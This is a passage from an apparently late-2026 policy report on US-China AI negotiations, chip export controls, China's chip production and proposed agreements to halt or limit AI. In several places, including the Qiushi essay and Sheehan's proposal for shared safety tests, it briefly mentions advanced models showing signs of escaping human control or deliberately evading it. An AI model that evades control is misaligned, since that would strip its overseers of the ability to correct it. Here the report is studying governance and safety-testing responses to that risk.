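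Washington and Beijing may also have made a private bargain in 2026 that does not appear in public documents. There is a precedent in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States secretly promised to remove its missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement, and both it and the Soviet Union hid the promise for years. However, the 2026 AI commitments are so vague that it is hard to see what either Washington or Beijing would have gained in return for a secret concession.

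The talks are still far from a trade-style deal on AI. They also provide little evidence of how such a deal would change if China no longer needed American chips, because a promise to exchange testing methods does not depend on chips. Chip dependence would matter once one government asked the other to give up something valuable, such as its largest training projects.

### What the leaders want

Trump has shown little interest in new rules. In September he said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and called the Department of Justice the main guardrail, according to Mills. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A year earlier, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

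His agreement to "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen could mark a change, but only if the guardrails require something American companies do not already do. Bessent has continued to argue that American laboratories must stay ahead, and calls their lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A US government with that view could accept shared tests or a hotline much more easily than a cap on its most advanced projects.

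Xi has called for human control of AI at each of the last two summits. At APEC he also urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). In the same speech, he praised the large number of new AI models and their use across many industries, and did not propose slowing AI development.

The two governments also disagree about where countries should make AI rules. Guo Jiakun said in September that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The bilateral dialogue suits Washington better because it doesn't give other countries a vote.

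In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published a much stronger warning. Its essay on global AI governance argued that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

Xi's diplomatic statements are weak evidence of his private views, because a country that is behind in AI has reason to urge caution on the leading country whatever it believes. The Qiushi essay is somewhat better evidence because party officials are among the journal's main readers. It suggests that fear of losing control of AI has become an acceptable subject in senior party circles. But the essay does not commit the government to anything, and China's plans to spread AI through its economy continue.

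### Public opinion

In the poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is proved safe, which suggests that a president could find public support for restraint. The Chinese public appears more enthusiastic about AI in general. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. However, Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the general population.

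These questions measure different things, since somebody can like a chatbot and still oppose superintelligence. Neither was about an agreement with the other country. American voters who want AI companies to slow down might reject a deal if they thought China would cheat. Xi does not have to win an election, so Chinese opinion probably constrains him less, but it also gives him little reason to hold back AI products that people like.

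### Technical talks or binding limits

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay modest. It would initially cover three kinds of risk: AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. Experts from both governments would compare how they test for these risks before a model's release and how they reduce them. They would meet regularly and contact each other between meetings about urgent problems.

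Under the approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, each country would adopt safety measures for its own reasons, not only because the other had done so. The Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons is an example, since each president would have wanted that control even if the other had refused to endorse it. Parallel action requires little trust and no inspectors. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is similar.

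MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip controls and access to American models out of the talks. They also warn against pressing China to restrict its open-source models, whose files anyone can download and change. China relies on such models to spread its technology at home and abroad, and would see the pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. They also reject offering China better American chips in exchange for limits on these models.

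Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, favours safety agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He, too, would keep export controls out of the safety talks, but tighten them separately. Paul Triolo does not expect arms control, but thinks the governments could define red lines for cyber operations, biological risks, military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals go beyond what the next stage of talks can achieve.

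The choice of agreement depends on which danger the governments are trying to reduce. Washington and Beijing both lose if a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, so each has reason to test for that danger whatever the other does. Sharing expertise can improve those tests. A race to superintelligence is different if each government thinks it would gain by going ahead while the other held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and better testing alone does not remove the reason to race.

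Technical talks could still make a mutual pause easier to sustain. If Chinese and American experts found the same dangerous behaviour in their models, their leaders might take the risk of a catastrophe more seriously. The experts would also learn how the other side tests its systems, which would help if the governments later wanted to check compliance with a limit.

In the Caixin commentary, Gilad Abiri proposes a step between information-sharing and a cap on AI. He argues that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. A shared minimum for testing would demand more than an exchange of advice, because some companies would have to delay a release. It would still let both countries build more capable models, and it would do little about a dangerous system that a company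 used internally and never released.

Starting with technical talks may also weaken Washington's position if China is becoming less dependent on American chips, because several years of confidence-building could use up the period in which Washington has the most to offer. But if American negotiators demanded limits at once, China might stop attending, as both sides have so far agreed only to things that required them to give up almost nothing. The governments could reduce this risk by negotiating separately over chips and limits while the technical experts continued to meet.

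## Chips as leverage: controls, refusals and remaining dependence

The United States can trade chips for limits on Chinese AI only if Beijing wants the chips enough to accept the limits. Washington has never offered that trade. Since 2022 it has withheld chips, sold weaker ones, offered better ones for a fee and restricted the renting of chips abroad. These episodes are still evidence of how much leverage it has, because they show what each government would do to get supplies from the other.

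| Episode | What Washington offered | What Washington wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls of October 2022 | Nothing | To hold back Chinese AI | Chinese companies stockpiled chips, smuggled them and developed their own |
| H20 ban and return, 2025 | Sales of a weaker chip | 15% of the revenue, and perhaps rare earths | Beijing told companies not to buy |
| Mineral dispute and truce, 2025 | Relief from some export controls | Rare earths | Both governments suspended their newest restrictions |
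| H200 rule, January 2026 | Sales of a much better chip | A 25% charge and a cap on volume | No sales by mid-May |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Nothing | To stop Chinese companies renting chips they couldn't buy | Chinese developers expect delays |

### The 2022 controls and the H20

The October 2022 controls cut China off from the chips used to train the most advanced models, the tools used to make those chips and the parts used to build those tools. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls this a "freeze-in-place" strategy, since it would hold Chinese hardware at a fixed level while American companies moved ahead. Washington did not say what China could do to have the controls lifted, so Beijing had no clear concession to offer. Chinese companies could only find ways around the controls or learn to do without American technology.

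Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, just before the United States restricted it, according to Epoch AI. Huawei also used a shell company, Sophgo, to buy about $500 million worth of processor wafers from TSMC in Taiwan.

These foreign supplies make it hard to judge from Huawei's output how well the controls work. Rhodium Group reported that in mid-2025 American officials put Huawei's capacity at 200,000 AI chips a year, while others expected 700,000 or more once they counted processors from TSMC. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025. Many of them contained Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory, so the total does not show that China could have made as many on its own.

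The H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within the American limits, was too slow to be much use for training the largest models, but its plentiful fast memory made it good at running them. The chip brought in $12–15 billion in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), and Chinese companies rushed to buy more after DeepSeek's success in January 2025.

Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, the same day it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. The Trump administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. But Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns. Brookings reports that no sales followed the reversal, and Nvidia stopped making the H20.

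American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the H20 ban was meant as leverage. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the US had allowed sales to China again in exchange for rare earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Bessent had earlier told the Senate there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". In July, officials said for the first time that they had always intended to use the ban in negotiations. If so, the threat was badly designed, because Beijing had not known what would get the ban lifted.

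### Minerals as counter-leverage

China's own export restrictions got a faster response. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. When US officials then warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips would violate US export controls, China held back licences for rare earths and magnets, which threatened production lines around the world.

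To have something to trade, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and later withdrew the restriction. Rhodium Group distinguishes such "transactional" controls, which Washington uses for bargaining, from "foundational" ones, such as those on chipmaking tools, which are meant to keep China from making advanced chips. Washington was much more willing to trade the transactional controls.

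In the Busan truce of October 2025, Washington suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies but kept its controls on chipmaking tools. China's leverage over minerals therefore brought relief from new American restrictions but did not restore its access to the best technology.

Restricting minerals probably worked quickly because a car factory without magnets has to stop once its stocks run out. An AI developer that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones, so its models fall behind gradually and its government has more time to look for substitutes.

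### The H200 offer

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in January. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider each license application on its merits instead of normally refusing it.

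The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200's TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8).

Exporters have to show that sales to China won't delay American orders, and shipments to China of a chip such as the H200 can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory has to test samples before export, and Chinese buyers have to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The US government would also collect a 25% charge.

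These conditions protect American buyers, bring in revenue and keep the chips from military users, but they do not limit Chinese AI. A Chinese company that met all of them could have used its H200s to train the largest model it could afford, so the offer did not test whether Beijing would accept limits in return for chips.

Washington approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies, but none had bought one by mid-May 2026. Trump said that China "chose not to" because it wanted to develop its own chips. The H200 is about twice as fast as Huawei's best chip at 8-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, so poor performance was not Beijing's reason for refusing it.

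Brookings offers several explanations. Chinese officials had seen Washington allow the H20, ban it and allow it again, and expected the same to happen with the H200. They also wanted to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. And they may care less about having the best model than about spreading good models through the economy.

The Brookings commentary compares China's refusal of foreign chips with its treatment of foreign payment cards. From the early 2000s, China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market while a Chinese network, UnionPay, improved. Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment until 2024, when UnionPay was already just as good. This precedent shows Beijing will accept a worse product for many years to build its own. But payment technology changed slowly enough for UnionPay to catch up. In AI, a long chip shortage could set China back much further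 if the leading companies use their systems to speed up their own research.

### Closing the rental route

While Beijing was refusing H200s, Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero (2026) says in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that these companies dominate the region's rental market.

A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832), older chips that are as fast as the H200. Operators can't avoid the limit by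 dividing the work between linked sites.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent has also been Washington's main spokesman on AI talks with China. Neither BIS's announcement nor the published results of the Shenzhen summit included an offer to relax the rule in return for anything.

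Within a week, people familiar with two Chinese developers described the rule's likely effects to reporters. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

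Chinese developers have trailed the American leaders by an average of seven months since 2023. If each Moonshot release still brought the same improvement but took twice as long, a developer starting seven months behind would be about 13 months behind a year later.

Some of the delay is also due to American companies getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. A source told The Business Times that this had already delayed GLM-5.5 before the chip rule took effect. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also treats the chip rule and the barriers to distillation as a combined threat. The Moonshot estimate is better evidence of dependence on chips, because it is specifically about losing overseas computing power.

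The rule is also expensive for other countries. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects relying on Chinese customers may now be at risk. Malaysia has also advised data centre operators not to serve seven companies on an American blacklist, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November, from $7.72 to $7.19. Lower Chinese demand may have contributed, but such a small fall could have other causes.

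### How much compute China makes for itself

In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but estimates of Huawei's production suggest that they had not. The table uses Epoch AI's figures to compare Huawei's production with Nvidia's. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

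| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5.6 times |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Computing power of 2026 output, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of 4-bit operations per second | 2 | 13.5 | 6.8 times |
| Memory speed of the same chip, in terabytes per second | 4 | 8 | 2 times |

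Nvidia's lead over Huawei in number of chips is shrinking, but its chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Epoch AI expects the gap in peak speed to grow to about 17.5-fold in 2027. Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

The comparison leaves out other chip designers in both countries. Epoch AI attributes about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power to Huawei, so adding Huawei's Chinese competitors would raise the Chinese total to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia also sells worldwide, so its output does not measure what American developers receive.

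Chips seem to be scarcer in China than buildings and electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, estimate that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity, compared with 56 in the United States, though these figures include ordinary data centres.

### Dependence for training and for running models

Training a leading model is the hardest job to move to Chinese chips. Thousands of chips have to work together for weeks and exchange results constantly, so faults and poor software can ruin a training run. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. According to an Epoch AI analysis, Chinese developers were likely to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years, mainly because the software for Chinese chips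 is unstable and poorly documented.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it used 50,000 Chinese chips to train a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Chinese developers may therefore be able to train large models without Nvidia, but at a higher cost and on a smaller scale than their American rivals.

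Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of that scale. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much power the buildings could use. They inferred which chips were inside from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales.

Cottier and Bye estimate Horinger's computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much, so Horinger has about 7% of its capacity (3% to 12% across the confidence range). They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. China is therefore weakest in the very large projects that an agreement on superintelligence would probably try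 to limit.

China depends less on American chips for running trained models than for training them. Running a model divides easily between small groups of chips. It also has two stages that need different hardware. Processing the request takes a lot of calculation, while generating the answer mainly requires fast memory. Huawei makes a separate version of its Ascend 950 for each stage and saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory for the second.

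Huawei may be competitive on price for work that depends on fast memory. If its best chip costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it gives buyers as much memory speed per dollar as a $40,000 Nvidia B300. In December 2026, TechNode reported that DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model.

But Huawei can't make enough of these chips. In September 2026 it put off selling AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). A Chinese company that finds the Ascend 950 good enough for its service may therefore still need American chips because it can't get enough of Huawei's.

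### Fabrication, memory and tools

SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, can fit about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre of silicon, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. Huawei can compensate by making chips larger or putting several in one package, but a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei reduced the size of the Ascend 950's processor, probably so that SMIC could produce more working ones.

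Memory is a more immediate constraint. Epoch AI estimates where Huawei gets the memory for the 1.5 million AI chips it will make in 2026:

| Source of memory | Huawei chips, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese companies can supply | 750,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory from the old stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory made in China | 240,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

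About a third of the chips need foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its smuggling figures are speculative because they rely on unexplained jumps in two distributors' sales.

If Huawei made only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its computing output would be no more than about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This estimate excludes chips with slower memory, which account for half of Huawei's production in 2026. Counting each chip that could use Chinese memory as half an H100 gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. China could therefore produce more computing power on its own than the 1% estimate suggests, but many of the chips would suit only some kinds of work.

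China's dependence on foreign tools will probably last longest. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese companies to produce their own version of ASML's most advanced machines until after 2030. Rhodium Group noted in 2025 that foreign companies had continued to service some of SMIC's existing equipment, so existing Chinese factories need outside help too.

China is better placed in packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one chip. Chinese companies have long experience with it, and American controls do not cover many of the tools. Besi, a Dutch maker of chip-bonding machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from 27% in the first half of that year.

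### How China can refuse a sale and still be dependent

Suppose a Chinese developer gets 40 units of computing power from Chinese chips and rents another 60 from a data centre in Malaysia that uses Nvidia chips. If Beijing stops the developer from importing H200s, it still has all 100 units, but it drops to 40 if Washington then closes the rental route. Beijing's refusal to buy chips therefore does not show how much China would suffer without American computing power.

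Nobody has reliable figures for how much US computing power China rents through the cloud. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cloud companies don't publish these figures and apparently don't give them to the US government either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses this computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

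In June 2026, Brookings, drawing on Paul Triolo's work, called the reported rentals too small to show substantial dependence. But Moonshot feared that its release schedule would slow by half or more, which suggests that rented chips are very important to at least one leading developer. Both could be right, since the rentals could be a small share of China's total computing power but a large share of what its best laboratories use for training.

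Beijing and Chinese companies also have different interests. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent compete with Huawei in cloud computing and would rather not rely on it for chips. Brookings expects DeepSeek, Moonshot and other developers would be delighted to have more American chips. The government can overrule these companies, and it also cares about chipmakers, so it can accept weaker models now in the hope of a stronger chip industry later.

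The November rule makes it harder for Beijing to keep refusing H200s. If it now lets companies import them, that will be strong evidence that it had been able to refuse because companies could rent chips instead. If it continues to refuse while its developers fall further behind, offering chips will give the US little leverage in talks, even though China still depends on US chips.

### Should the United States sell?

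Lutnick said the Trump administration wanted to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack". On this view, chips are most useful as leverage if China keeps buying them. Sales also deprive Huawei of customers and the experience of serving them. Under what Rhodium Group calls a "sliding scale", Washington would allow the sale of better chips to China as Chinese chips improved, so that Nvidia always had something more attractive to offer.

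The approach gives Beijing a reason to support Huawei even if it wants Nvidia's chips, because each improvement in Chinese chips would lead Washington to release a better American one. Rhodium Group also doubted that developers would stop preparing for another ban, and Beijing's refusals in 2025 and 2026 confirmed that doubt.

The Brookings commentary concludes that the United States has lost the Chinese market and should avoid losing others. It predicts that extending controls to third countries would mainly isolate American companies. The trouble in Malaysia's data centre industry partly supports this prediction, but Huawei can't replace American suppliers while it has no chips to spare for export.

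Opponents of sales care more about AI capability than about market share. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about who gets advanced AI and that semiconductors are only the means. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. By Epoch AI's figures, three million H200s would have more than three times the computing power of Huawei's whole output in 2026.

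The January rule would probably have prevented sales on that scale. For China to receive three million chips, American customers would have had to receive six million, slightly more than the total number of AI chips, of all kinds, that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Even a few hundred thousand chips would have added substantially to China's supply.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises both sides for treating chips as a permanent chokepoint. Smugglers evade the controls, better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and countries can benefit from widespread use of smaller models. Washington's frequent policy changes also make it hard for allied governments and companies to plan. The commentary recommends combining chip controls with limits on large-scale training and on cloud access to advanced models.

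The argument about algorithms is weaker than it looks, because American developers can also use better algorithms and have more chips to run them on. Smuggling is a real problem, but Epoch AI roughly estimates that smuggled memory accounts for only about 15% of the chips Huawei will make in 2026. The argument about inconsistent policy has more support, since China refused the H200 largely because of its experience with the H20.

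These episodes suggest that the United States is better at using chips to slow China down than at using them to obtain concessions. Restrictions have worked, though imperfectly, without depending on Beijing's cooperation, whereas an offer works only if Beijing accepts it, and Beijing has twice refused. A long period of uninterrupted sales might have made China more dependent, but Washington abandoned that approach in 2022 and cannot easily return to it.

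No episode shows whether Beijing would accept limits on AI in return for chips. China might value a supply guaranteed by a wider agreement more than the H200 offer, which Washington could withdraw at any time. To make such a guarantee credible, the US government would have to give up some freedom to change the rules, for example by agreeing to a fixed delivery schedule.

### When could dependence end?

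How long China will depend on foreign chips varies with what it needs them for. It could make enough chips to run most of its ordinary AI services several years before it can match the largest American training projects. The main forecasts cover chip production and quality, and none includes a date for complete independence.

| Forecast | Made by | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| China makes as much computing power as three million H200s no earlier than 2028 or 2029 | CFR, before any H200 sales | China continues to expand production without large imports |
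| With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output stays around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 | Epoch AI, September 2026 | Chinese memory production grows quickly, and Huawei gets most of it |
| Horinger reaches 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028 | Epoch AI, November 2026 | Two more buildings open, the second with Ascend 950 chips |
| Huawei's chips remain three to four years behind until at least 2030 | Epoch AI, September 2026 | China doesn't get the most advanced lithography machines |
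| Huawei's 2030 output is 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output | Epoch AI, September 2026, as an optimistic case | Chinese memory production for AI grows 18-fold from the end of 2026 |
| Huawei matches the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 | Huawei, 2026 | It can stack layers of transistors in large numbers |

The projection for Horinger comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which also mentions an unconfirmed report that the site could eventually have 50 buildings.

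Huawei's target for 2031 relies on LogicFolding, its name for stacking one layer of transistors on top of another. Huawei plans to do this because SMIC can't make transistors much smaller. It is starting with phone chips and expects to use the technique in an AI chip in 2030. Nvidia plans to stack more advanced layers in 2028.

This is much harder for AI chips because they are larger. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of a factory's 137-square-millimetre phone processors come out without defects. With the same density of defects, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI processors would work. If the factory stacked two pieces without testing them first, about half of the stacked phone chips would work (0.7 × 0.7), but fewer than 2% of the stacked AI chips would.

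Epoch AI's optimistic case implies that Huawei's computing output will roughly double every year until 2030. A rough extrapolation of that growth beyond 2030 puts Huawei at a quarter of Nvidia's 2028 output in about 2031 and at all of it in about 2033. Nvidia would probably be making much more by then. But China may not need to match a company that supplies the whole world, and a quarter of Nvidia's 2028 output could be enough for many Chinese developers.

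China could therefore become largely self-sufficient in chips for running ordinary models before 2030, but it will probably still want American chips for the largest training projects into the early 2030s. Faster progress in memory production or stacking, or AI systems good enough to help redesign chips and factories, would bring both dates forward. A large increase in the computing power needed for leading models would delay them.

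American policy will also affect how long China depends on American chips. If Chinese laboratories can't rent Nvidia chips, they will have to use more of Huawei's. Their engineers will find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them, as American developers have done for Nvidia. The November rule could therefore slow Chinese AI over the next year or two but end China's dependence on American chips sooner.

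## Proposed agreements and how compliance would be checked

Researchers and commentators have proposed agreements that would limit AI far more than anything Washington and Beijing have accepted. The table lists five of these proposals, from least to most demanding.

| Proposal | Limit on AI | American gain | Chinese gain | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety tests | None | Safer Chinese models | Safer American models and testing expertise | None |
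| Access to a protective model | Time for defenders to catch up when a model crosses a capability threshold | Chinese restraint in cyberspace | Help in finding software weaknesses | Not specified, but Washington could end access |
| Presidential "AI deal" | Guardrails against catastrophic harm | Less risk of Chinese escalation | Assurance that Washington won't use AI to undermine its government | Not specified |
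| Conditional treaty | A halt to unsafe training when models come close to escaping control | Freedom to develop AI until then | The same freedom, and equal rules on chips | Restrictions on computing power |
| MIRI's draft halt | Bans on large training runs and some AI research | No Chinese superintelligence | No American superintelligence, and an equal veto | From extra monitoring to military attack |

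### Shared tests and a protective model

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes that American and Chinese experts compare how they test for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or deliberately evading human control. Some tests are risky to share, because knowing how to detect an ability can help a developer build it. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

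The talks would also show each government how well the other understands a danger. If Chinese officials said they took a risk seriously, American experts could learn from technical discussions whether the Chinese side had done any work on it. American officials could also study China's system for registering and testing models, which Sheehan thinks has not slowed innovation much.

Sheehan would have the United States reject any Chinese offer to trade safety work for chips, because he thinks a government that treats safety as a concession will do it badly. His plan would therefore work much the same regardless of who made China's chips. But it puts no limit on AI, and a government that found its rival neglecting safety could only complain. Sheehan accepts that the plan may prove insufficient.

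*Before parity*, an April 2026 article, proposes a more valuable offer to China, in which Anthropic's engineers would use Claude Mythos to look for weaknesses in the software of selected Chinese companies that are important to the whole economy, with a cap on their use of the model. In return, China would show restraint, which is vaguely defined but seems to include not hacking civilian infrastructure. Both countries would also give defenders time to catch up whenever a new model crossed an agreed capability threshold.

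The offer would lose value as Chinese models improved. Anthropic's founder expected Chinese and open-source developers to match Mythos within six to twelve months. Washington could, however, renew the offer with a newer model. Chinese companies might also refuse it, because an engineer who found a weakness in a bank's software could tell the American government how to exploit it.

### Two versions of a presidential deal

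In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) urged Trump to negotiate an "AI deal" with China. They expected export controls to delay powerful Chinese AI but not prevent it, so they wanted the United States to bargain before China mobilised its industry. They thought that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to their rule, China could build a data centre of five or ten gigawatts much faster than the United States could.

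Under the deal, Washington would assure Beijing that it did not intend to use AI to destabilise the Chinese government. Both countries would adopt safeguards against catastrophic accidents and misuse, and each would check the other's compliance, probably by tracking the use of computing power. Brundage and Werner suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

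The main objection to the deal is that Brundage and Werner have not yet defined what the guardrails would forbid or what would happen after a breach. The American assurance also raises the commitment problem.

Jason Hausenloy proposed a stricter version in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025). The two countries would keep competing on ordinary AI, such as systems for discovering drugs, but neither would build superintelligence. If necessary, Trump could threaten cyberattacks on any data centre used to break the deal. This plan needs a clear boundary between the two kinds of AI, which would be as hard to draw as a red line for MAIM.

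### A treaty that takes effect near danger

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a conditional treaty in TIME. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would develop AI freely until models came too close to escaping human control, and then halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) developed the idea in *International Agreements on AI Safety* after reviewing other recent proposals.

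A conditional treaty could appeal to people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous. Those who think it will happen in two years would want the limits ready, and those who think it will take ten would expect the limits to impose no burden for most of that time.

An article in the South China Morning Post describes how the treaty might work. An international network of AI safety institutes, which would have to admit China, would judge whether a model was safe. Governments would make developers cooperate by controlling their computing power. The same rules would apply to both countries and would replace the controls that the United States now imposes alone.

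The trigger, a finding that a model is unsafe, is the weak point of this kind of agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous abilities, so governments should stop development well before that point. American and Chinese institutes might also disagree about whether a model is unsafe when the stakes are highest, because the leading country would lose the most from such a finding about its own model.

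### MIRI's draft halt

A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at MIRI would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. It measures a training run by its FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, including any made before the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
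| Training below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Keeping AI chips together or linked | Computing power above that of 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

The ban on new models starts at a low level of training compute. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit, and by mid-2025 developers had already made between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models, because many are freely available and no government could recall every copy.

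The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. They concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, and they would allow work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

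The United States and China would make up the first Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body would run the monitoring. Any training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

An agreement would protect each country from the other's superintelligence and from its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries paused but others did not, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two governments would therefore have to bring everyone else into the agreement or restrain them.

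One drawback Scher and colleagues list is that the United States would give up its technological lead. They also admit that tracking researchers and centralising chips could help authoritarian governments, though they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more. The biggest obstacle is that neither government currently wants a halt. MIRI proposes reaching one in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Shared safety tests would fit that first stage.

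The draft may also need stricter rules now than when MIRI wrote it. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. If today's models can, inspectors would have to monitor how people use them as well as whether anyone is training new ones.

### How inspectors would check a limit

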